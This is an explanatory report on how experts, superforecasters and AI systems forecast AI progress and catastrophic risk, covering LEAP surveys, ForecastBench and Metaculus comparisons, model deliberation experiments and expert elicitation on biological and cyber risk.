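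The published figure is hard to interpret because the same answer can reflect very different beliefs, depending on how accurate an expert expects the panel to be. An expert who answers 23% and trusts the panel completely believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. One who gives the same answer but expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't puts the chance at about 16%. Under titotal's assumptions about the panel, the answer implies a chance of less than 1%.

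Nobody knows which of the three questions respondents thought they were answering. The question took up three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. By early December, the institute had corrected the report to describe 23% as the average expert's estimate of the share of panelists who will choose the rapid scenario.

The researchers asked about the panel because they wanted a question they could score. They also argued that forecasting a group's verdict separates a stubborn person's own view from what the evidence will persuade others of. They pointed out that their main findings rested on many other questions, and titotal accepted this. But readers can't tell from one answer both what someone expects of AI and how far that person trusts the panel. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly, even though nobody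 can score it, and then adding a scorable question about the panel.

LEAP's spring 2026 question about AGI avoided part of the problem by asking for the probability of a majority verdict, but that is still not the probability of AGI itself.

### LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe in 2026

In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts directly about catastrophe, which it defined, as the XPT had, as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts assuming slow and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives their medians without either assumption.

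| AI causes a catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid AI progress is associated with five times the risk by 2050 and 2100, and about 12 times the risk by 2030. Slowing AI down might not cut the risk by the same factor because, as with mask mandates, a world with rapid progress may differ in other ways, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries.

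The experts' 5% for 2100 lies between the XPT medians from four years earlier, which were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The XPT's 12% came only from AI specialists, while LEAP's experts also include economists and policy specialists, so the change from 12% to 5% doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried. The institute's summary reports the catastrophe forecasts as medians, so readers can't tell from them whether most experts are near 5% or the panel contains two camps like those in the collaboration.

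Experts also disagreed about how much of the total risk comes from AI. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the share was about 30%. Those who gave AI a large share thought it would be involved in almost any catastrophe, while others thought the remaining risks were substantial on their own.

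The three groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster show a different pattern from their forecasts of extinction. LEAP's respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters in the XPT gave much lower estimates than AI experts for extinction, but LEAP's superforecasters gave a slightly higher median than its experts for this smaller disaster. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

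Experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. For the typical expert, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by that date. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, reports much higher figures. Its panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, if nothing much changes. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than the death of a tenth of humanity. But definitions can't easily explain the whole difference, because LEAP's smaller disaster has the same financial threshold and a much lower one for deaths. The Delphi panel also considered slow harms such as inequality, which may never show up as a single event.

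Other forecasts from the ninth wave will be easier to check. The median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because the models were already public. Experts expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. If progress is rapid, they gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

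### Are forecasts of unprecedented events worth having?

There is a good case for giving these numbers little weight. Nobody can check whether people who say 5% about human extinction are right 5% of the time, and the XPT found no clear link between short-term accuracy and long-term estimates. Most forecasters of AI catastrophe weigh the same few arguments, so averaging may leave much of their error. Their answers may also depend heavily on the question's format.

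Forecasters have done badly even on unprecedented events in the near future. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026, shortly before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium problem, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. But it fits the earlier pattern, and people who misjudge AI's abilities a few months ahead are unlikely to be precise about its effects in 2100.

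Defenders of such forecasts can reply that a decision implies a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that a government values at a loss of $10 trillion. If the government rejects the measure as too expensive, it is acting as though the risk is below 0.2%. Stating an estimate explicitly at least lets other people challenge it. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues that even modest improvements in forecasting, limited to the next one to five years, would save a very large number of lives in expectation.

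The reply shows that officials need some view of the risk, but not that a survey's average is a good one. The expected benefit also depends on the improvements being real and on governments acting on them. Still, a rough forecast can be enough for some decisions. In the example, forecasts of 1.7% and 10% both justify the measure, but the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't. If the government instead values the loss at $20 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.1%, so the measure is worth its cost on either camp's forecast and nobody has to decide how to combine the two.

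## What changes when the forecasters are AI systems?

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters were about as accurate as the best human ones on questions that resolve within a few months. They also make a large poll very easy to run, since anyone can ask one model the same question a thousand times. But a thousand copies of a model mostly lack the differences in knowledge and thinking found among a thousand people.

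### How accurate are they?

AI systems caught up faster than many people expected. Shortly before Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger published *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025, the forecaster Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. At the time, superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters, with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5.

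By July 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

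Half of ForecastBench's questions come from data series such as share prices, and AI systems matched superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. In July, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on these questions. The institute thinks the results fit AI systems and superforecasters being equally accurate better than they fit an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much.

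AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI forecaster from the company Preseen came third in spring 2026, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but still likens these to exhibition results. Effort affects cup rankings a good deal. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' analyses, reports that one of Metaculus' own simple bots finished 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

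#### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a stricter comparison, in which ten of its professional forecasters answer some of the same new questions as the bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can read one another's forecasts and comments. The bots can't see any of this, so they can't copy it. As Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains, the organisers pick a team of ten bots by their scores on other questions, combine each team's forecasts (by the median, for yes/no questions), and compare the two. If a yes/no event happens, the bots' score is

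100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

and if it doesn't, the same formula uses the two probabilities of "no". Suppose the bots say 80% and the professionals 90%. The bots lose 12 points if the event happens and gain 69 if it doesn't.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
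| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

If all the questions had been yes/no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.3 would mean about 0.3% less. The professionals still did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins.

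The best individuals are still mostly human. In spring, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot. In summer, four did (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). The bot and professional teams still scored nearly the same, so combining forecasts must have helped the bots more. That makes sense if the professionals had already used one another's forecasts and comments, which would leave less independent error for a median to remove.

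### How a leading system makes a forecast

Cassi's system first breaks a question into smaller ones and writes search queries for them. If the question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by March, the smaller questions might be whether it has hired banks and how long similar companies took to file. The system then collects recent articles and discards any that are old or irrelevant. Several models read the remaining articles, and each gives a probability with its reasoning. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the forecast.

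This design combines polling with structured discussion, the two approaches used with human forecasters. The earlier models serve as a small poll, and the last model acts like a Delphi facilitator who is allowed to choose the answer. Other builders leave out the final model. The best open-source bot in Metaculus' spring tournament, nostreambot, takes the median of forecasts from several companies' models. Its builder rightly included xAI's Grok because Grok's errors have a low correlation with the others'.

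Good software around a model improves its forecasts. In autumn 2025 the top five bots beat a plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus' scale. Plain models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good software is worth roughly nine months of model progress. Prize-winning bots called a model about 28 times per question, compared with seven for the others, though builders who pay for more calls may also be more careful in other ways.

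Many builders recalibrate the result with a method called Platt scaling, which replaces the log odds of a forecast with

a + b × log odds

where a and b come from resolved questions. If b is above 1 this extremizes the forecast, and if b is below 1 it moves the forecast toward 50%. The value of a corrects a general lean toward yes or no. On Metaculus' bots it improved the Brier score for yes/no questions by 0.016. About two fifths of the autumn winners also capped their most confident forecasts, because a bot that misreads one question and answers 99% can lose a season's gains.

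### Objections to the parity claim

#### An old human baseline

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters' scores come from a single round in July 2024, when people worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company points out that superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and that teams beat individuals in the Good Judgment Project's experiments.

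*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 39 superforecasters took part and that 57 of their market questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, up to 3,076 of them, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for difficulty. Dominus found that the mix of easy and hard market questions gave almost no advantage to either side. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

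The objection is valid for ForecastBench but not for Metaculus' comparison, where people and bots answer the same new questions and the people can talk to each other. When Good Judgment published its reply in July, it could cite Metaculus' finding that professionals were winning every season by a large margin. The spring results, published in September, showed almost no margin. Two independent tests with different weaknesses now have about the same result, at least for short-term questions.

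Live questions matter here because some earlier claims of parity came from questions that had already resolved. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.108 for its system and 0.111 for superforecasters. When a system searches for news about a past event, it may find an article written after the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* reported this kind of leak in 1.65% of search results. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid the problem by asking about future events.

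#### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, so a system could score well by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Good Judgment complained that nobody had checked whether the newer systems do the same.

Dominus calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying. ForecastBench converts adjusted Brier scores into an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50.

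| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's plain models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. Chance alone would make a couple of entries look good, and once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, none clearly beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Other people had singled out both before the analysis, so it is reasonable to test them alone. Each then beats the price by a statistically significant margin.

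Copying may therefore explain why many AI entries scored respectably, but it can't explain Cassi's score. Even copying the newer price from the day the forecasts were due would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters had the market price too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

The plain models did little better than a coin toss without the market price, and when given the price, they would have scored higher by repeating it unchanged. These models couldn't search for news, so full systems with search probably depend less on prices. Still, anyone who averages a market price with an AI forecast may be counting the price twice, because the forecast may already reflect it.

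Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations cited market-based trackers. Superforecasters did better than both the system and the market in September 2025 by staying at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But one correct forecast of 100% can't show that the extra confidence was justified.

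Trading profits would be better evidence, because a forecaster can't make money by only matching the market price. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on a betting platform in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, but founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention their results.

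### When models read one another's forecasts

If AI systems forecast about as well alone as skilled people do, they might also gain from discussion. Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested this in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, using 202 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models first forecast separately. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, looked for flaws and new arguments, and forecast again. The group's answer was the median.

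Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one of these models. For each question, the researchers prepared three pieces of background information taken from comments by Metaculus users, and either showed all three to every model or showed each model a different one. The scores below are log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.69.

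| Models | Information | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 |
| Different | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 |
| Copies | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 |

Only the improvement for different models with shared information was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it was small. The typical probability assigned to the actual outcome rose from about 61% to 62%. Schneider and Schramm didn't adjust for running four tests, which together have about a 7% chance of producing at least one result this strong by luck. Different models with separate information gained just as much on average, but their results varied too much from question to question to rule out chance.

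Discussion should help most when each member knows something the others don't, as in a human panel. The experiment couldn't test this because the background information was nearly useless. Models that saw all of it did not forecast significantly better than models that saw none.

#### Discs, papers and football

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also found a benefit from mixing models in a later study, which adapted an experiment on human discussion groups. They used three small, cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered alone. The three then took turns in a chat, writing messages of about seven words, until they agreed or reached ten rounds.

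In one task, the models estimated how many plastic discs were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. The average of a group's separate answers was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, while the answer the group agreed on after discussion was off by a factor of about 2.5. Models that saw one another's numbers without discussing them also improved, but by less. These results match what happened when people could exchange reasons.

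In another task, they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had chosen half of the papers for a talk and rejected the other half. The groups' agreed ratings predicted the reviewers' decisions better than the averages did. Reviewers make mistakes, so this measures agreement with people more than the quality of the papers.

The models were also tested on the 2026 World Cup, predicting the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches before each round. The discussion groups' combined forecasts were more accurate than the average of all the separate forecasts on 31 of the 44 events. Their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of prices on Polymarket, a betting platform, although the models were given only the teams' names and knew nothing about football after July 2025. That is impressive for such small models, but the market's favourite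 won 35 of the 44 events, and 44 events are too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy.

| Task | Did discussion beat averaging? | Did three copies of one model gain from discussion? | Which single model beat the mixed group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting discs | Yes | No | Gemini |
| Rating papers | Yes | No | Claude |
| World Cup | Yes | Not tested | Gemini |

On each task, the organisers could have done better by using one model and skipping the discussion, but they would have had to know which model to choose. Gemini was the best at counting discs but less accurate than the group at rating papers. As with human experts, a mixed group is safer when there is no track record to compare. An organiser with enough resolved questions of the same kind could find the best model and use it, or at least leave out the worst.

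Each study used only one set of models, and those in the second were far from the strongest available. It isn't clear that a group of the best models in late 2026 would gain as much.

### Copies are cheap but not independent

Asking one model many times helps a little, because its answers vary from run to run and averaging reduces that variation. Metaculus' simple bots forecast each question five times for this reason. But every run relies on the same training, so if the model has learned something wrong about how a central bank works, all the runs share the error and averaging doesn't remove it.

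Extra runs of the same model add little, as the formula for correlated errors shows. Suppose each run of a model is typically off by 10, and the correlation between errors is 0.9 for two runs of the same model and 0.5 for runs of two different models. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them.

| Forecasts averaged | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One run of one model | 10.0 |
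| 1,000 runs of one model | 9.5 |
| One run of each of four models | 7.9 |
| 250 runs of each of four models | 7.7 |

Four forecasts from different models beat a thousand from the same one. After that, running each of the four models 250 times hardly matters.

Discussion between copies has the same limit. Three copies given the same articles have little new information to exchange, and when one makes a mistake, the others are likely to accept it. Giving copies different articles should help in principle, but Schneider and Schramm's test of this failed because the information wasn't useful. Telling copies to act as different characters doesn't seem to help either. Metaculus tried it in one bot and in a small experiment with 30 questions, and found little or no improvement.

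Even bots from different builders can be less varied than they look. Among independent builders who answered Metaculus' spring survey, the top ten all used one of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Different companies' models may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same public text and their searches find the same news and market prices.

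Metaculus' tournaments show that adding bots without regard to quality or variety can make a team's forecasts worse. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone, but adding more bots lowered performance. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.3 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.1. The weaker bots probably caused most of the decline, since they added too little variety to make up for their lower skill.

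Copies of a model that have read the same articles have no separate evidence, so their average forecast should not be extremized unless the model's record shows that its forecasts are usually too cautious.

### AI forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters seem to underestimate AI, as people do. Leading AI and human forecasters gave a 5% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2026, shortly before OpenAI published one. Alexander says both kinds of forecaster have been too low every year, though some experts doubt that AI is a special case.

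The systems' prompts also give reason to expect this bias. Metaculus tells its simple bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly. This advice is sensible in general, since 67% of the yes/no questions in the spring tournament resolved as no, but it is poor advice for a field in which records are broken every few months.

A model's knowledge also stops at the end of its training. The models in the World Cup study were between one and two years out of date when they made their forecasts, and a gap like that matters more in forecasting AI than in forecasting most subjects. Searching for news helps, but a search for predictions about AI will also turn up surveys and market prices whose forecasts have been too low. If an AI system reads that experts expect a breakthrough in 2050 and answers 2048, its agreement with them isn't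 independent. An organiser could test for this influence by giving some copies of the system the experts' forecasts and others only the raw record of progress.

Extending a trend has worked better, at least for predicting AI's own forecasting ability. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute fitted a straight line to ForecastBench scores and projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, four months before the central date, it announced that AI had likely reached parity.

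#### "What if" questions

Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and AI forecasters have been weaker at predicting this. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. Experts there told Alexander, who wrote in November 2026, that the systems had probably improved but were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

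Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision causes, as with mask mandates and Covid deaths. One way around this is to make a separate forecast for every combination of the other factors that matter, such as the state of the economy before an election, and then compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes/no factors give 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a panel of people, but an AI system can forecast them all, and at least one company already offers something similar.

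Nobody can rerun an election to see what a different decision would have changed, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play it out many times and compare the true effect with the forecast. The game is much simpler than the real world, but it may show how much less accurate AI systems are at predicting what a decision would change than at predicting what will happen.

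## What do polls and panels each cost and give a decision-maker on AI?

A government office could run about six waves of a poll like LEAP with the expert time that went into the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The office would learn what a few hundred experts expect on many questions, and whether their opinions are changing. With a panel like the collaboration, it would learn why about twenty people disagree on one question, and what news would change their minds.

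### The price of expert time

The 277 experts in LEAP's second wave spent a median of 44 minutes each, or about 200 hours in total. The collaboration took about 1,200 hours, with medians of 80 hours for the 11 sceptics and 31 for the 11 concerned participants. Both totals are estimated from medians, so they will be too low if a few people spent much longer than the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues report that each participant in the collaboration spent between 25 and 100 hours, so its true total must be between 550 and 2,200 hours.

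Two other studies suggest that this time is worth $100 an hour. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) paid economists and AI specialists that rate in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) paid cybersecurity experts $200 for a two-hour workshop in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. The table uses the hourly rate for all four exercises.

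| Exercise | Experts who finished | Time each | Total hours | Cost at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LEAP wave | 277 | 44 minutes | 200 | $20,000 |
| Economists' study | 147 | 8 hours | 1,180 | $118,000 |
| Adversarial collaboration | 22 | 80 or 31 hours | 1,220 | $122,000 |
| Cyber-risk workshop | 7 | 2 hours | 14 | $1,400 |

These figures exclude the organisers' own work, such as writing questions and moderating about 35 hour-long calls in the collaboration. They also exclude the time LEAP's other respondents spent on the second wave, which was about 90 hours for superforecasters and about 490 for the public.

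A poll takes much more expert time if it runs all year. Twelve LEAP waves would take about 2,400 hours, twice as many as the collaboration. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asks its paid forecasters for 10 hours a month, so a standing group of 20 would also spend 2,400 hours a year.

### What the time buys

The poll's main advantage is its size. If a quarter of all experts hold some view, an estimate of that share from a random sample of 277 will typically be off by about 2.6 percentage points, and one from a sample of 22 by about 9. Only the larger sample can show whether economists and computer scientists have different expectations. In LEAP their expectations are mostly similar, so an office that can reach only one of these professions may not lose much. Polling the same people again also shows whether opinion is changing, which a single debate can't do.

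But experts in a poll spend little time on each question, about nine minutes if a wave has five. Murphy and colleagues report that experts' written reasons averaged 92 words, which is enough to name a mechanism but not to answer an objection to it.

Panel members have time to raise objections, and they can change the questions. In the collaboration, a participant suggested the survey that found the two sides much closer over a thousand-year horizon. Someone who notices that a questionnaire asks about the wrong period usually can't change it. Panel members can also find out that they were using a word differently before anyone treats the difference as a disagreement about AI.

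### What can go wrong

#### Who takes part

About 28% of LEAP's first respondents had ties to the effective altruism movement, compared with 14% of the people invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight, the overall results hardly changed.

Recruiting was harder for the economists' study. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and 3% completed the survey. They invited every Nobel laureate in economics and many other famous economists, but only two of them are in the final sample of 69 economists. The economists who took part were younger and less cited than those invited, and only 35% were from North America, although the questions were about the US economy. Weighting by experience and continent had little effect on the results, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences, such as how interested people were in AI.

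Panels usually have no list of invited people to compare with the participants. In the collaboration, the organisers and the project's funder had a large say in who took part. The organisers also chose which possible cruxes to test, about 11 every two weeks. Another team might have found different cruxes with the same participants.

#### Effort and secrecy

Low effort is mainly a problem for polls. LEAP pays people for taking part and rewards accuracy, but an expert can still copy the starting figure and add a little. Panel members have to defend their numbers, which makes this harder, but they can still drop out, as half the experts in the XPT did.

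Staff at the leading AI companies made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave those who answered about twice the weight, but that can't recover what those who didn't respond know. Confidentiality rules may explain some of the gap, although nobody has established this. Secrecy should be a bigger problem for a panel, because an employee who has seen an unreleased model can let it influence an anonymous forecast without saying why, but can't give it as a reason in a discussion.

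### Three designs for questions about AI

#### Biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do.

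The median expert's forecast was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, or to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

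Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers ran the test themselves because the experts had linked this result to so much extra risk. They found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the virologists in April 2025. A survey that asked only for the overall risk would have produced the 0.3% estimate without showing that it rested on an outdated view of AI.

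It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that after o3's result, the institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts about almost the same kind of outbreak, and their median was again 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the two groups differed, but it gives some reason to doubt that experts raise their forecasts as much as they say they will.

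The second survey also asked people to predict the results of a randomised trial. Over eight weeks, 153 beginners tried three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus, some with only the internet and others with AI models as well.

| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
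| Everyone's median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, although the samples were too small for the differences to be statistically significant. Experts had underestimated AI's score on a test about laboratory work but overestimated how much it would help beginners do that work. An office that raised every AI forecast because polls had been too low on benchmarks would have made the forecast about beginners less accurate.

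#### Economic effects

Karger and colleagues' survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, with a final sample of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Nobody discussed the questions, but the survey was unusually demanding for a poll. Respondents forecast the US economy first without assuming a particular pace of AI progress, and then under slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The researchers also checked each person's answers for consistency and wrote to people with inconsistent answers so that they could revise them.

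| Median economist's forecast | Overall | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2030 | 61.0% | 59.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work, 2050 | 58.3% | 55.0% |

Asking for forecasts under each scenario can show why people disagree. Suppose one economist forecasts growth of 2.2% and another 2.6%. They may both expect 4% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 30%. Or they may both give it a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 3% growth with it and the other 5%. The overall forecasts are the same in both cases, but the economists should discuss how likely rapid AI progress is in the first case and how much it would affect growth in the second.

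Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, so more information about AI's abilities would not resolve most of it. The finding also implies that a wrong forecast of AI progress would do limited harm. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, and the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 is only 0.8 percentage points higher if it happens.

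None of these forecasts can be scored before 2030. The median economist's forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts the researchers compared it with, most of which are close to 2%. An office can conclude that these economists were more optimistic than most of the other forecasters, but not who was right. The 14% also needs careful interpretation because respondents were predicting which scenario a panel of experts would later choose, as in LEAP.

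#### Cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues wanted to turn benchmark scores into estimates of harm. They asked experts at a workshop to consider a criminal gang that had already tricked its way into a large company's systems, and to estimate the chance that it would then succeed in making and using malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI. The experts saw five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that task but none harder.

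The procedure was a very short version of the IDEA protocol. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five to discuss it in groups, and two and a half to revise it. They put the gang's chance at 30–35% with the models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The panel was too small to give these numbers much weight. Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers also excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, so as few as five complete sets may remain. The remaining experts still differed widely. Everyone had also seen the 25% figure, so the small increase for existing models may partly reflect that starting point.

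No later evidence shows whether the estimates were right, because nobody has counted how often gangs succeed at this step with and without AI. But the best AI score on Cybench more than doubled during 2025, so the upper end of the experts' range became relevant within a year.

A full risk estimate takes far more work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses with ten risk factors, each estimated at five levels of AI ability. Every expert makes 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revises them in a second round. At five minutes per estimate, the two rounds would take over eight hours, and in practice the process lasts weeks or months. To save time, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses a simulated panel of AI "experts". *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which evaluates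 such panels, cites an earlier study in which AI ratings of future scenarios correlated only moderately with people's. A simulated panel could help find badly worded questions with little effort, but treating its agreement with human experts as independent support is risky.

### A worked case

Suppose a health ministry is considering a $10 million programme to improve hospitals' data backups. It worries that AI-run ransomware could close a large emergency department for a week, at a cost of $200 million. The programme would halve the chance of this, so it is worth the money if the chance without it is above 10%. The forecasts below are invented.

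In the first poll, the ministry asks 150 experts how likely criminals are to obtain, within two years, AI that can run most of an attack, and how likely a closure is if they do. Nearly everyone answers about 70% to the first question. On the second, half say 5% and half say 50%, so their overall forecasts are 3.5% and 35%. The two groups mostly agree about AI but disagree about what hospitals can withstand.

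There is good evidence for this step. Experiments on crowds support collecting answers separately first, and the economists' study shows that conditional questions can locate a disagreement. The ministry needs a panel only because the camps fall on opposite sides of 10%. If the camps had said 15% and 35%, the ministry could have funded the programme straight away.

For the panel, the ministry invites five people from each camp, picked at random from those willing, and asks each for 20 hours. They work in two separate groups and give private forecasts at the end. They soon find that some people had counted an emergency department as closed if it was sending ambulances elsewhere. The main difference, though, is that one camp assumes hospitals can restore their data from backups in two or three days, while the other assumes attackers will destroy the backups first.

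Reasonable evidence supports collecting final answers privately and using separate groups, though much of it comes from trivia questions. The adversarial collaboration suggests that people from opposing camps can work out what would change their minds, but the ministry shouldn't count on them to agree. Random selection would limit the organisers' influence over who takes part, but it is unknown whether it would produce as good a discussion as hand-picking people who argue well.

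The ministry gathers new evidence by running a recovery drill at 40 hospitals and finds that 12 can't restore their data within a week. New evidence is worth paying for because it can correct a mistake that all the forecasters share, as the laboratory trial did for virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters.

The ministry then polls the original 150 experts again. A random half see the drill's results and the panel's arguments, and the other half see only the corrected question. Among those who saw the results and arguments, the camps now put the overall chance at 14% and 25%, so the programme is worth its cost on either forecast. Among those who saw only the corrected question, the camps still say about 3.5% and 32%, so clearer wording alone changed little.

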